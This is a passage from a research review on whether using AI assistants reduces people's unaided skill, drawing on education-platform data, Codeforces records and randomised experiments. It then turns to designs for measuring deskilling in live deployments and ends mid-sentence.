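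A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. On ALEKS, graph problems require the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to hand over. If students use AI to avoid work, the time they spend on word problems should fall relative to the time they spend on graph problems. The model for topic j in quarter q is:

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (word problem) × (quarters since ChatGPT)

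The topic effect absorbs lasting differences in difficulty, and the quarter effect absorbs changes that affect all problems equally, such as a weaker intake of students or a new version of the platform. Only a growing gap between the two kinds of problem affects β. For college students, β was −0.0284, or about 2.8% less time each quarter and 26.9% less over eleven quarters. The decline was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who have less unsupervised access to chatbots. These estimates use 3.2 million interactions between 2015 and 2025.

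Spending less time does not necessarily mean learning less, since a student who has become more efficient would also finish sooner. Rismanchian and colleagues address this with a college placement test that some students take under supervision (proctored) and others take alone. The table shows how word problems changed relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters.

| | Supervised test | Unsupervised test |
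|---|---|---|
| Response time | No change | 11.6% shorter |
| Odds of a correct answer to a retention question | 25% lower | 85% higher |

Students became faster at word problems only when they were unsupervised, so AI use is the most likely reason for the time saved. A general improvement in speed should also have appeared under supervision.

The retention questions come closest to measuring unassisted skill. ALEKS normally chooses questions based on its estimate of what a student knows. If answers copied from a chatbot inflated that estimate, the student might later face harder word problems and get more of them wrong without knowing any less. Rismanchian and colleagues therefore used only the one question in every 30 that ALEKS assigns without regard to its estimate. A 25% reduction in the odds would lower a success rate from 60% to about 53%.

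A simple before-and-after comparison of test scores would have mixed the effect of AI with the after-effects of the pandemic, changes in who goes to college and any changes to the test. Comparing two kinds of problem removes the part of these influences that affects both equally. Supervision means the scores measure what students can do without a chatbot, and random placement prevents the platform's choices from affecting the result. Of these three features, the Polish colonoscopy study has a counterpart only to random placement, in that dates determined when AI was off.

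The design still assumes that retention of word and graph problems would have changed in parallel without AI. A decline in students' reading would violate this assumption, because it would hurt them more on word problems. The 85% rise in unsupervised tests does not rule out such a decline, since a chatbot can do the reading there. Rismanchian and colleagues say they can find no alternative that predicts the whole pattern, but poorer reading combined with AI-assisted cheating could produce most of it. The supervised response times are some evidence against this explanation, because students would be expected to slow down on word problems if they found the text harder to read, and they did not.

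There is also much less evidence on skill than on time. The skill estimate comes from 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions, about 300 a quarter, and the confidence interval for the reduction in odds runs from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues also reshuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" 1,000 times to see how often chance would produce so large an effect. The p-value was 0.056, or 0.027 when they reshuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. The data begin in mid-2020, so they could check for parallel trends over only about nine quarters before ChatGPT. They found no sign of divergence, but a test on so few answers could miss it.

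The study does not measure AI use, and the students whose learning time fell are not those who took the placement test. It therefore cannot show that the students who used a chatbot are the ones who later failed the retention questions. The 25% is an average over users and non-users, so the effect on heavy users could be much larger. The figure is also more likely to reflect knowledge that students never acquired than knowledge they lost. Students usually take an unsupervised test and then practise on the platform before taking the test that counts. A student who answers the first test with a chatbot may get credit for topics they have not learned, and so get less practice on them.

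### Practice habits on Codeforces

Yao's own study follows individuals for longer, but its measure of AI use is indirect. Yao collected records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on short problems and enter contests that give them a chess-like rating. The site does not record AI use, so Yao inferred AI-like practice from three habits: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and resubmitting less often within half an hour of a failure.

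The main comparison is between users who had the same average rating before ChatGPT but practised differently afterwards. It includes 6,690 users who remained active, of whom 1,407 were on the finals rosters of two elite competitions. These competitions admit people through qualifying rounds and hold their finals without AI, usually in person. Among the 5,283 users not on the rosters, a signature one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or about 6% of the average gain of 300 points. Among those on the rosters, there was no clear association.

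Among elite entrants, the same difference in signature was associated with a gain about 4 points smaller, with a confidence interval from 16 points smaller to 9 points larger. This lack of a clear association is weak evidence that elite entrants were unaffected. The estimated difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

Yao also split users by when they first entered a rated contest. The table shows the change in rating gain per unit of the signature score (a standard deviation is about 1.5 units), with standard errors in brackets.

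| First rated contest | Other users | Elite entrants |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −3.8 (3.5) | −2.7 (5.8) |
| 2019–June 2021 | −10.7 (3.1) | −0.2 (5.1) |
| June 2021–2024 | −23.1 (5.9) | +13.7 (17.4) |

Among other users, the association is strongest for those who learned competitive programming after GitHub Copilot came out, as one would expect if AI were replacing their practice. But these users are also still learning quickly, so any poor practice habit might hurt them more than it would hurt someone with ten years of experience.

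These figures measure the effect of AI only if the signature measures AI use and users with the same earlier rating would otherwise have improved equally. The first assumption is doubtful. People who started between 2019 and mid-2021, before Copilot or ChatGPT was released, practised almost exactly like later starters at the same stage of their careers. The newest entrants also succeeded on the first attempt more often than the oldest group, but not on the easiest problems, where AI should have helped most. Yao concludes that AI alone does not explain the change in practice. Yao has better evidence that the signature is not just a measure of skill, since higher-rated users showed slightly less of it before AI tools existed.

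The second assumption fails if some users lost interest and stopped debugging their failed solutions, which would strengthen the signature and slow their progress even without AI. Yao answers that controlling for how much people practised does not change the difference between the two groups. The difference is still fragile, because a hidden confounder that explained 2.4% of the remaining variation in both the signature and the rating gain would remove it. For comparison, a user's earlier rating explains 15.7%. Elite entrants were also more likely to be dropped from the analysis for inactivity (43% against 34%). When Yao relaxed the activity requirement as far as possible, the signature was associated with significantly smaller gains among elite entrants too.

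The rating is also an imperfect measure of unassisted performance. Codeforces does not supervise its contests, did not restrict AI use in them until September 2024, and cannot enforce the restriction. Some users may have kept their ratings up by using AI during contests, which would hide part of any loss of skill.

One of the elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, avoids this problem because contestants work in person without AI. Among contestants who started after Copilot's release, those whose practice had shifted further towards the signature did slightly better. Compared with the oldest group, a shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, and the average team solved 4.8. This result is based on 67 contestants, and teams of three share a score.

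Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice and fail the qualifying rounds, while others use it to practise better and get through. This would account for both the slower gains on the open site and the better scores in the finals. However, selection could produce the positive association in the finals even if AI helped nobody. Suppose AI-heavy practice harms everyone's skill a little. Someone who practises that way and still qualifies must have had more talent or better coaching than the typical qualifier, and those advantages would also raise their score in the final. Qualification is then a collider, like later editing in the earlier example. Yao controls for earlier rating and university, which reduces this bias but cannot remove the part due to talent not yet reflected in the ratings.

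## What randomised experiments show about skill after AI use

In several experiments, researchers gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen people, took it away, and then tested everyone without it. Because assignment is random, the difference between the groups' unaided scores estimates the skilling effect, at least for the short period the experiment covers. Analysts do not have to assume parallel trends or similar patients. But the estimated effect is positive in some experiments and negative in others.

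### Three experiments that found a loss

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. In each session, pupils practised mathematics problems, then took an exam on their own. The researchers randomised the help available during practice. One group had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to GPT-4. Another had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had no AI, only traditional resources such as the textbook, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

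An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades. Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher in practice but about the same as the control group in the exam. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning with either chatbot. Fan adds that the tutor result suggests, but does not establish, that better design can prevent the loss.

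In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers and gave half of them a chat assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks using Trio, a Python library new to them. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, could write the complete solution on request. The control group had the same instructions and could search the web. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on the library without AI.

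The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which was not statistically significant, and did much worse on the quiz. The AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Both this study and the Turkish one report a result "17% lower", but here that means 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the control group's score. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. With 26 people in each group, the size of the loss is very uncertain.

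Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by fixing its own errors. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and the groups' quiz scores differed most on debugging questions. Four people in the control group did not finish the second task, while everyone with AI did.

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for the third set of experiments, mentioned earlier. Some participants lost their AI assistant, GPT-5 in a sidebar, just before the last three problems.

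| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably much too large. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could solve the practice problems by copying the assistant's answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. If the researchers had removed 26% of the AI group too, and the additional people removed had solved a tenth of the final problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 72%, almost the same as the control group.

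This is the same mistake as controlling for a field that accepting suggestions has changed. The second experiment avoided it by basing exclusions on a test that everyone took before the AI was available, and the gap fell to 6 points.

### An experiment that found a gain

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student received a short introductory reading and had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers randomly assigned students to use either only ordinary resources, such as Google and Wikipedia, or those resources and AI, with a ChatGPT account already open on the screen. Students took a test straight afterwards, then took another test and wrote a second essay about a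 week later. AI was forbidden for all three.

On the first test, the control group got 56.3% of questions right and the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. A week later, the control group averaged 49.5% and the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. This gap was also 0.27 standard deviations, because scores on the second test varied less. The AI group's unaided essays were clearer and more relevant to the question, but their overall quality was not significantly better.

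Some of the first gain may come from cheating, because students who had been allowed AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on that test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of the gain. Students in the bottom quarter by grades or admission-test scores benefited less, gaining only about 0.05 standard deviations.

### Why the signs differ

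The table puts the results on a common scale. The −0.19 for the Turkish pupils comes from Contractor and Reyes, who compare their result with estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The overall average is a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, so a loss is not typical.

| Experiment | Time with AI | What the control group had | Unaided test | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
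| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Practice part of each session | Textbook and notes | Same session | −0.19 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Instructions and web search | Minutes later | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Most of a 15-minute session | Practice, with solutions shown after mistakes | At once | −0.20 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Reading, Google and Wikipedia | At once | +0.27 |
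| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Reading, Google and Wikipedia | A week later | +0.27 |

Much of the difference may come from the task and what the control group did. In the fraction experiments, the control group practised the kind of problem on the final test and saw the correct solution after each mistake. Anyone who asked the assistant for answers missed most of that practice. At Middlebury, the control group had to find information and write an essay, while the test asked about facts and concepts. Students with AI spent about 5 percentage points less of their time on writing and 4 points more on reading and searching. The assistant did some of the work that the test did not measure, which left students more time to learn the facts and concepts it covered.

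Incentives and time pressure also differed. Middlebury students could win money for correct answers, and both groups studied for about 33 minutes. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked people to finish as fast as they could. Liu and colleagues also did not pay for correct answers. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result holds study time fixed, and that students who use AI to finish early might learn less. They cite an experiment by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who did their homework unusually quickly and well.

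The interface also matters, and the Turkish experiment provides randomised evidence of this because it assigned pupils to one chatbot or the other. Middlebury students gained with unrestricted ChatGPT, so a plain chatbot is not always harmful. Other designs can produce larger gains. Fan describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised replying with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts, and their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

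Length of use and delay before testing explain less of the variation in results. Most participants used AI for well under an hour, whether the result was positive or negative, and the gain at Middlebury was about the same size after a week. Results after longer delays also vary. Fan cites an experiment by Barcaui in which students who had used a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than a control group on a surprise test 45 days later.

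These explanations fit the results, but the experiments differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to separate the causes. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no statistically significant difference in effects by length of use, type of learning task or AI platform.

### A loss of skill or a reaction to losing the assistant

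*Skinner's AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, argues that Liu and colleagues measured withdrawal rather than damage to people's abilities. The researchers gave the assistant every problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type one word and get the correct answer. After about ten minutes, they cut off this help without warning. According to the post, ending any reliable reward would produce a similar dip, and the pretest better measures what people could do. The post contrasts this set-up with real use, where access comes and goes and answers vary in quality, and with the months of routine use in the colonoscopy research.

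Giving GPT-5 the answers probably matters less than the post suggests, because it can solve fraction problems by itself. The main effect was that participants didn't have to copy out each problem. That made asking for help very easy, but code completion is even easier to use because suggestions appear without a request.

The objection about withdrawal is stronger. In the second experiment, the control group also lost a sidebar before the final problems, but theirs contained only solutions they had already seen, so they lost much less. Three final problems are also too few to show whether people would soon have recovered. The objection applies less to Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Their participants knew a quiz was coming, and it tested what they had learned about a new library, so a brief loss of motivation is a less likely explanation for the 17-point gap.

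Liu and colleagues concede much of this. They describe their assistant as maximally helpful, and say it is an open question whether one that asked guiding questions would avoid the harm. They also call for experiments over many sessions. They suggest, much as the critic does, that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They and the critic disagree mainly about whether a dip produced in this way is evidence about ordinary AI use.

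### Who asks for answers

Most of these four experiments randomised access to AI, and the Turkish one also randomised the interface, but none randomised how people used the AI. People with access chose whether to ask for answers, ask for explanations or ignore the assistant, much as a developer chooses whether to accept a suggestion. Comparisons between people who used the AI differently are therefore observational, and selection can bias them as it biases estimates from usage logs.

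Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how large this bias can be. After the final problems, people in the AI group reported how they had mainly used the assistant. The pretest scores below are calculated from the published final scores and average changes.

| Group | People | Pretest | Final problems | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | +1 |
| AI group, asked for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | −11 |
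| AI group, asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | +5 |
| AI group, did not use it | 37 | 78% | 89% | +11 |

The people in the last row and the control group both practised without AI, so using AI cannot explain why the former solved 89% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%. More capable or more determined people were probably less inclined to ask for help. The pretest, which consisted of three easy problems, barely detected this difference, as the two groups' scores were only 2 points apart.

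A company with only a usage log would have data on just the AI group. In that group, people who used the assistant solved 68% of the final problems on average and people who did not use it solved 89%, so using AI appears to lower performance by 21 percentage points. Subtracting each subgroup's pretest score reduces the apparent loss to 17 points.

The randomised comparison gives a much smaller figure. The AI group as a whole scored 6 points below the control group, and 88% of its members used the assistant. If having the assistant made no difference to people who ignored it, the average loss among users was

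6 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 7 points.

Selection therefore made the estimate about three times too large, and adjusting for the pretest removed less than a third of the error. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 37 non-users, but the direction of the bias is fairly clear.

There is no randomised result to check the contrast between answers and hints against. People who asked for answers finished 11 points behind people who asked for hints. The way they used the assistant could have caused this gap, but so could selection. Suppose AI use lowered everyone's score by 7 points, whatever they asked for. Without AI, the answер group would then have scored 72% and the hint group 83%. A gap of that size between self-selected groups is plausible, since by the same reasoning the non-users would have beaten everyone else by about 14 points if nobody had been offered AI.

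The pretest offers some support for the idea that asking for answers is worse than asking for hints. People who asked for hints scored 5 points lower on the pretest than people who asked for answers but did better on the final problems, so greater initial skill with simple fractions does not explain their result. They may have been more persistent, though, which the pretest could not show because people skipped only about 1% or 2% of its problems. After attempting the final problems, people described how they had used the AI, so a poor result may have influenced what they said. Liu and colleagues say these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

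Other experiments have the same limitation. Shen and Tamkin grouped their AI users by six patterns of use, with two to seven people in each. The 12 people in the three highest-scoring patterns, who asked conceptual questions or requested explanations, averaged about 69% on the quiz, about the same as the control group. The 12 in the other three, who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, averaged about 33%. Anthropic says the analysis does not draw a causal link. Experience is one possible confounder, since Shen and Tamkin report that more experienced programmers spent less time actively coding and had better background knowledge.

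At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes used chat records to separate students who worked with the AI from students who had it do the work. A week later, the estimated test gains over the control group were 0.29 standard deviations for the first group and 0.19 for the second, but the groups were too small for this difference to mean much. The contrast was sharper for essays. Students who had the AI do the work wrote essays 0.54 standard deviations better than the control group's while they had access to it, but showed no advantage a week later. This change mostly reflects the difference between the AI's writing and the students' own. Participants in Wu and colleagues' logic-puzzle study also chose how much of the reasoning to do themselves.

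Researchers can learn more about style of use by randomising something that changes it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) randomised feedback among 704 people practising fractions with an AI assistant. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave complete answers only when explicitly asked. Between problems, a randomly chosen group saw feedback on how much help they had requested so far and what that implied for their skills. The feedback reduced the odds of requesting a complete answer by 53% and raised the odds of solving problems in the later unaided test by 51%. This would raise a 60% chance of solving a problem to about 69%.

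This is better evidence that style of use matters than any comparison between people who chose different styles. But it does not isolate the effect of asking for fewer answers, because the feedback may also have made people concentrate harder or take the practice more seriously. Maier and colleagues also tested rewarding correct answers with 10 points if people reached them alone or with general guidance, 5 if they had seen an intermediate result, and 1 if they had seen a complete solution. They found no evidence that the reward changed behavior or test results.

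### Experienced workers over months

The experiments show that access to AI can either improve or weaken people's ability to work without it. For working developers, the most relevant result is probably Shen and Tamkin's, since people often have to learn a new library on the job. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the control group did better at every level of experience. However, the participants did not need to know Trio for their jobs, and an engineer who expected to use it every week might have studied the assistant's code more closely.

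All the programmers were new to the library, so their lower scores reflect skill they did not acquire. The experiment cannot show whether an engineer who already knows a library well would lose that knowledge by accepting suggestions for a year. The same limit applies to the experiment with Middlebury students, who knew little about their topics beforehand. The fraction experiments did test an existing skill, but only over about 15 minutes.

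There is also no sound way to extrapolate from these sessions to months of work. A 6-point loss after one session might disappear as people adjust to working with and without the assistant, or it might grow as they miss a little practice every day. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to cause larger losses than a chat assistant because agents require less human participation. That is plausible, but their experiment did not include an agent.

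Researchers running a longer experiment would also have trouble keeping the control group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite stricter warnings. If a quarter of a control group used AI as much as the treatment group, the measured effect would be three quarters of its true size. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by changing the recruitment platform and checking screen recordings, but checking recordings for months in a workplace would be hard.

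METR's trials recruit experienced developers, but they measure how long tasks take with and without AI, not how well people work after months of using it. The colonoscopy studies followed experienced doctors for months, but did not randomise which doctors used AI.

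## Building randomisation into a live deployment

None of the experiments on unassisted skill followed experienced workers for months. A company that already runs an assistant is well placed to do such an experiment, because its software controls who has the tool, which suggestions appear and what reminders people get. It can randomise any of these, but the effect it measures depends on which one it randomises.

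### Randomising a nudge

A company that wants to know whether six months of regular AI use lowers developers' unassisted scores can use an encouragement design. It randomly chooses which developers get a nudge to use the AI, such as a weekly reminder, but leaves the choice to each developer. At the end, everyone takes a test without AI. Banning half of the developers from using the assistant would be unpopular, and many would probably ignore the ban.

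In this invented example, the nudge raises the share of regular users from 30% to 50% and lowers the average unassisted score by 1 point.

| Developers | Share | Score without the nudge | Score with the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the AI regularly either way | 30% | 76 | 76 |
| Use it regularly only if nudged | 20% | 70 | 65 |
| Do not use it regularly either way | 50% | 68 | 68 |
| Everyone | 100% | 70.8 | 69.8 |

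The company sees only the last row and the two shares of regular users, because it cannot tell which developers the nudge moved. But if the nudge changes nothing for the other 80%, the whole 1-point fall must come from the 20% it moved:

−1 = 0.2 × effect, so effect = −1 ÷ 0.2 = −5.

With Z = 1 for people who get the nudge, A = 1 for regular users and Y for the score, the general formula is

effect among people moved by the nudge = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) ÷ (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0]).

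Statisticians call this the instrumental-variable ratio, and the nudge is the instrument. It gives the right answer here even though regular users differ from everyone else. Among developers who got no nudge, regular users average 76 and the rest average 68.6. A comparison based on the log alone would therefore give an estimate of 7.4 points for the effect of using AI.

The −5 estimate applies only to the fifth of developers whose use of the assistant the nudge changed. It does not cover the 30% who use the assistant regularly anyway, and the company may worry about them most. The estimate is also imprecise, because dividing by 0.2 multiplies the sampling error by five. If scores have a standard deviation of 15, an experiment that fully controlled who used the AI would need about 140 people per group to detect a 5-point effect reliably. The encouragement design has to detect a 1-point difference,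 which takes about 3,500 people per group.

The calculation also relies on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the nudge affects scores only by changing who uses the AI regularly. Suppose the reminder includes a programming tip that raises the score of everyone who receives it by 1.5 points. The nudged group now scores 0.5 points higher than the other group, and the ratio is +2.5 instead of −5. A nudge can also make existing users use the AI more, or lead others to use it occasionally. Neither change affects the share of regular users, so the ratio would include any resulting loss of skill as if it came from the 20% who became regular users because of the nudge.

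Randomly assigned access to the tool is a poor instrument for the effect of accepting suggestions, for the same reason. In the earlier example, tasks take 10 minutes without the tool, 8 when the developer accepts a suggestion and 11 when she rejects one. At an acceptance rate of 30%, access adds 0.1 minutes on average. Dividing by 0.3 gives an estimate that each acceptance adds a third of a minute, although it saves 2 minutes compared with not having the tool. The estimate is wrong because access also makes developers spend time reading suggestions they reject.

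The ratio also assumes monotonicity, meaning that the nudge discourages nobody from using the AI. Suppose it persuades 25% of developers to start using the AI and annoys 5% into stopping. If regular use lowers scores by 2 points in the first group and 10 in the second, the average change is 0.25 × (−2) + 0.05 × 10 = 0. The company would conclude that AI use does no harm, even though it harms both groups.

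Where nearly everyone already uses the assistant, a reminder to use it will change few people's behaviour. The company could instead encourage people to use it less, for example by asking a random half to attempt each task before opening the assistant. But this request may break the exclusion restriction by making people concentrate harder, as the feedback in Maier and colleagues' experiment may have done.

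### Changing the price of help

The logic-puzzle study by Wu and colleagues, published in August 2026, nudged participants' use of AI by varying how many points they gave up for its help. Participants earned a point for each puzzle they solved by putting six objects in the right order. In the middle phase, one group could give up 0.1 points to see the correct position of one object, a second group could do the same for 0.18 points, and a third had no AI. Everyone worked without AI before and after this phase.

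| Group | People | Average requests | Gain in unaided speed, correct objects a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | none | 1.95 |
| High price | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Low price | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 |

The pattern suggests that cheaper help reduces learning. The instrumental-variable ratio for the two prices is (1.32 − 1.66) ÷ (6.67 − 3.33), or about −0.1 correct objects a minute for each extra request.

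That figure is almost useless because the price difference barely changed how many requests people made. The t-statistic for the difference in requests is 1.48, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 3 before an analyst trusts the ratio. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one request fewer to eight more, so the true difference, which is the ratio's denominator, could be zero. The prices may have been too similar, at about 1.5 cents per request in one group and 2.7 in the other.

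The exclusion restriction is doubtful too, because a higher price may lead people to think longer before asking without changing how many requests they make. In Wu and colleagues' statistical model, the share of time people spent working alone predicted their gain in ability, while the number of requests did not.

The study also reports the kind of comparison a usage log would allow. In the last phase, participants who had requested help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The 75 non-users appear to include all 42 people who never had access to the AI, so only 33 chose not to use it. The gap of 0.44 therefore mixes random assignment with personal choice and is not an estimate of the harm done by asking for help.

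In the published averages, the 82 people with access to AI gained 0.47 fewer correct objects a minute than the 42 without it, and 49 of the 82 (a share of 0.6) requested help. If access made no difference to people who never asked, the loss among those who did was 0.47 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.8 correct objects a minute. This is nearly twice the gap between users and non-users, but the samples are too small to tell whether selection made that gap understate the loss. Even the largest gap in the table, between the low-price and no-AI groups, has a t-statistic of 1.30. The clearest randomised result is that people in the low-price group later took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 in the no-AI group, with no difference in accuracy.

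### Randomly withholding suggestions

Randomising individual suggestions is much easier for a company than randomising people. The software generates a suggestion, then hides it with a fixed probability and stores it. The analyst can then compare suggestions that developers saw with similar ones that they did not. Because the company chose the probability, it knows the propensity score exactly, and a DR-Learner would estimate the effect correctly even with a poor outcome model.

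*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised experiment in a Wisconsin court. A formula recommended whether to require bail from each arrested person, and the judge saw the recommendation in a random subset of cases. Across 1,891 cases, seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with the formula 5.6 percentage points more often but did not improve the accuracy of the decisions. The experiment was single-blind, meaning the arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen a recommendation. The equivalent in a software company would be to keep code reviewers from knowing which suggestions the software had hidden.

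This design estimates the effect of showing one suggestion to people with a given history of use. For new users, this is the immediate effect. For experienced users, it also reflects any changes that earlier suggestions made to how they work with and without help. In the earlier example, people who have never had the assistant average 70 without it and 78 with it, while long-term users average 64 without it and 80 with it. Suppose the company hides half of all suggestions, and this halves the long-term change in both scores. Long-term users then average 79 when they see a suggestion and 67 when they do not.

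In general, if s is the share of earlier suggestions that people saw,

difference = immediate effect + s × (habituation effect − skilling effect).

Here the difference is 8 + 0.5 × (2 + 6) = 12 points, although the immediate effect is 8 and the effect of always having the assistant is 10. If the company hides only 2% of suggestions, the difference is almost 16. Loss of skill makes the assistant look more valuable because people do worse on the tasks where the software hides the suggestion.

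Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error for three ways people might adapt, assuming that their unaided skill stays the same. In each model, a person makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and sees a recommendation for a random share p of them. The recommendation is right with probability μ, and β measures how strongly past exposure changes the person's tendency to follow it. The last column gives the long-run error in the estimated effect of always having AI, for p = 0.5, μ = 0.8 and |β| = 0.2.

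| How people adapt | Long-run error | Example, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| They follow the AI more, right or wrong | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β | −6 |
| They follow it less after each mistake (β is negative) | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)(1 − μ)β | +1.2 |
| They learn when to follow it | −(1 − p)β | −10 |

Running the experiment longer does not remove these errors. In two of the three models, the errors make a useful assistant look less useful than it would be with constant use.

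Hiding one suggestion also affects how many appear later. JetBrains tested a model that blocked about 20% of requests for code completions, but de Moor and colleagues found that completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, because people changed how they worked and created more opportunities for a completion. Hiding a suggestion may therefore only delay help by a few seconds. Hiding every suggestion for a whole task would be a clearer test, although developers would soon notice and might put the task off.

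### Staggered starts and stops

To estimate the skilling effect, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising when each person's access starts and stops. The table shows a three-month version, with the group sizes that their formula gives for 1,000 people.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | 186 |
| Never | No AI | No AI | No AI | 225 |
| Start in month 2 | No AI | AI | AI | 161 |
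| Start in month 3 | No AI | No AI | AI | 183 |
| Stop in month 2 | AI | No AI | No AI | 114 |
| Stop in month 3 | AI | AI | No AI | 132 |

In month 3, using the scores above, comparing people who have just stopped with the never group gives a skilling effect of −6 points. Comparing new starters with the never group gives an immediate effect of 8 points, and comparing the always group with new starters gives a habituation effect of 2 points. In month 2, the never group can also include people who will start in month 3, because they have not had the assistant yet.

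The group sizes minimise the worst-case total error across all four effects. A company interested only in deskilling would put more people in the never group and the groups that stop. With 132 and 225 people in the two groups being compared and a standard deviation of 15, the confidence interval for the skilling effect in month 3 extends about 3.2 points either side of the estimate. That is narrow enough to detect a 6-point loss, but a 3-point loss could easily go undetected.

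Spreading people over so many groups also makes the estimated effect of always having AI less precise than in a simple two-group experiment. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of people who grow to trust the AI, the staggered design needed about 175 people to estimate this effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when earlier use had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when the influence was weak. But case-by-case randomisation gives no straightforward estimate of the skilling effect at any sample size.

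Few researchers have looked for these changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, using an AI research tool and checking its work by hand. They found that 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lingered after people lost the assistance. In the median trial, 89 people made 28 decisions each, fewer than many users of code completion make in a day.

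Many companies already introduce tools in stages, so randomising the order would add little work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. It finds that both tools increase coding productivity, but that slower code review offsets part of the gain from agents. The firms chose their own adoption dates, so the analysis assumes parallel trends, which randomised dates would make unnecessary.

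Random dates do not prevent people from influencing one another. Someone in the never group may ask a colleague to run a prompt, or copy code that an assistant wrote. Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving whole teams or sites the same schedule, which reduces this influence but leaves fewer independent units to compare. A company would also have to keep the same model throughout.

Taking the assistant away for a month may be the hardest part to carry out. The company can instead randomise only the start dates and give everyone a short test without AI. This still lets it compare long-term users with people who have not started, although a short test would miss any later recovery.

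### Linking logs to regular tests without AI

Fan proposes linking students' usage logs to tests they take without AI. The tests, one of them delayed, would cover the same topics as the logged conversations and include some unfamiliar problems. Fan also recommends testing everyone at the start to provide a baseline for later scores. A company could do the same with short programming tasks every few months. To establish cause, the company would still need to randomise start dates or nudges.

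Consent matters because employers could easily use the data to monitor staff. Fan's conditions for students include an opt-out with no penalty, a time limit on keeping the data, and a ban on using the results for important decisions about individuals. A research team would control the scores instead of teachers, which at work would mean keeping them from managers. Volunteers may differ from people who refuse, but if the company asks for consent before randomising, the randomised groups remain comparable.

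The stakes of the test can distort the results. People who are used to AI may not bother to try if nothing depends on the score, but they may cheat or practise for the test if pay or promotion depends on it. A small payment for each correct answer, with scores kept from managers, would give people a reason to try without threatening their jobs.

Switching off the AI is too risky in some work. If an assistant helps doctors find growths they would otherwise miss, switching it off during real examinations could harm patients. Doctors could instead mark growths in recorded examinations, and developers could fix known bugs in a copy of the company's code. Recorded examinations show whether a doctor notices a growth, but not how well the doctor moves the camera to find it.

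The tests also need more people than a company might expect. To compare two detection rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power (a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference), each group needs about

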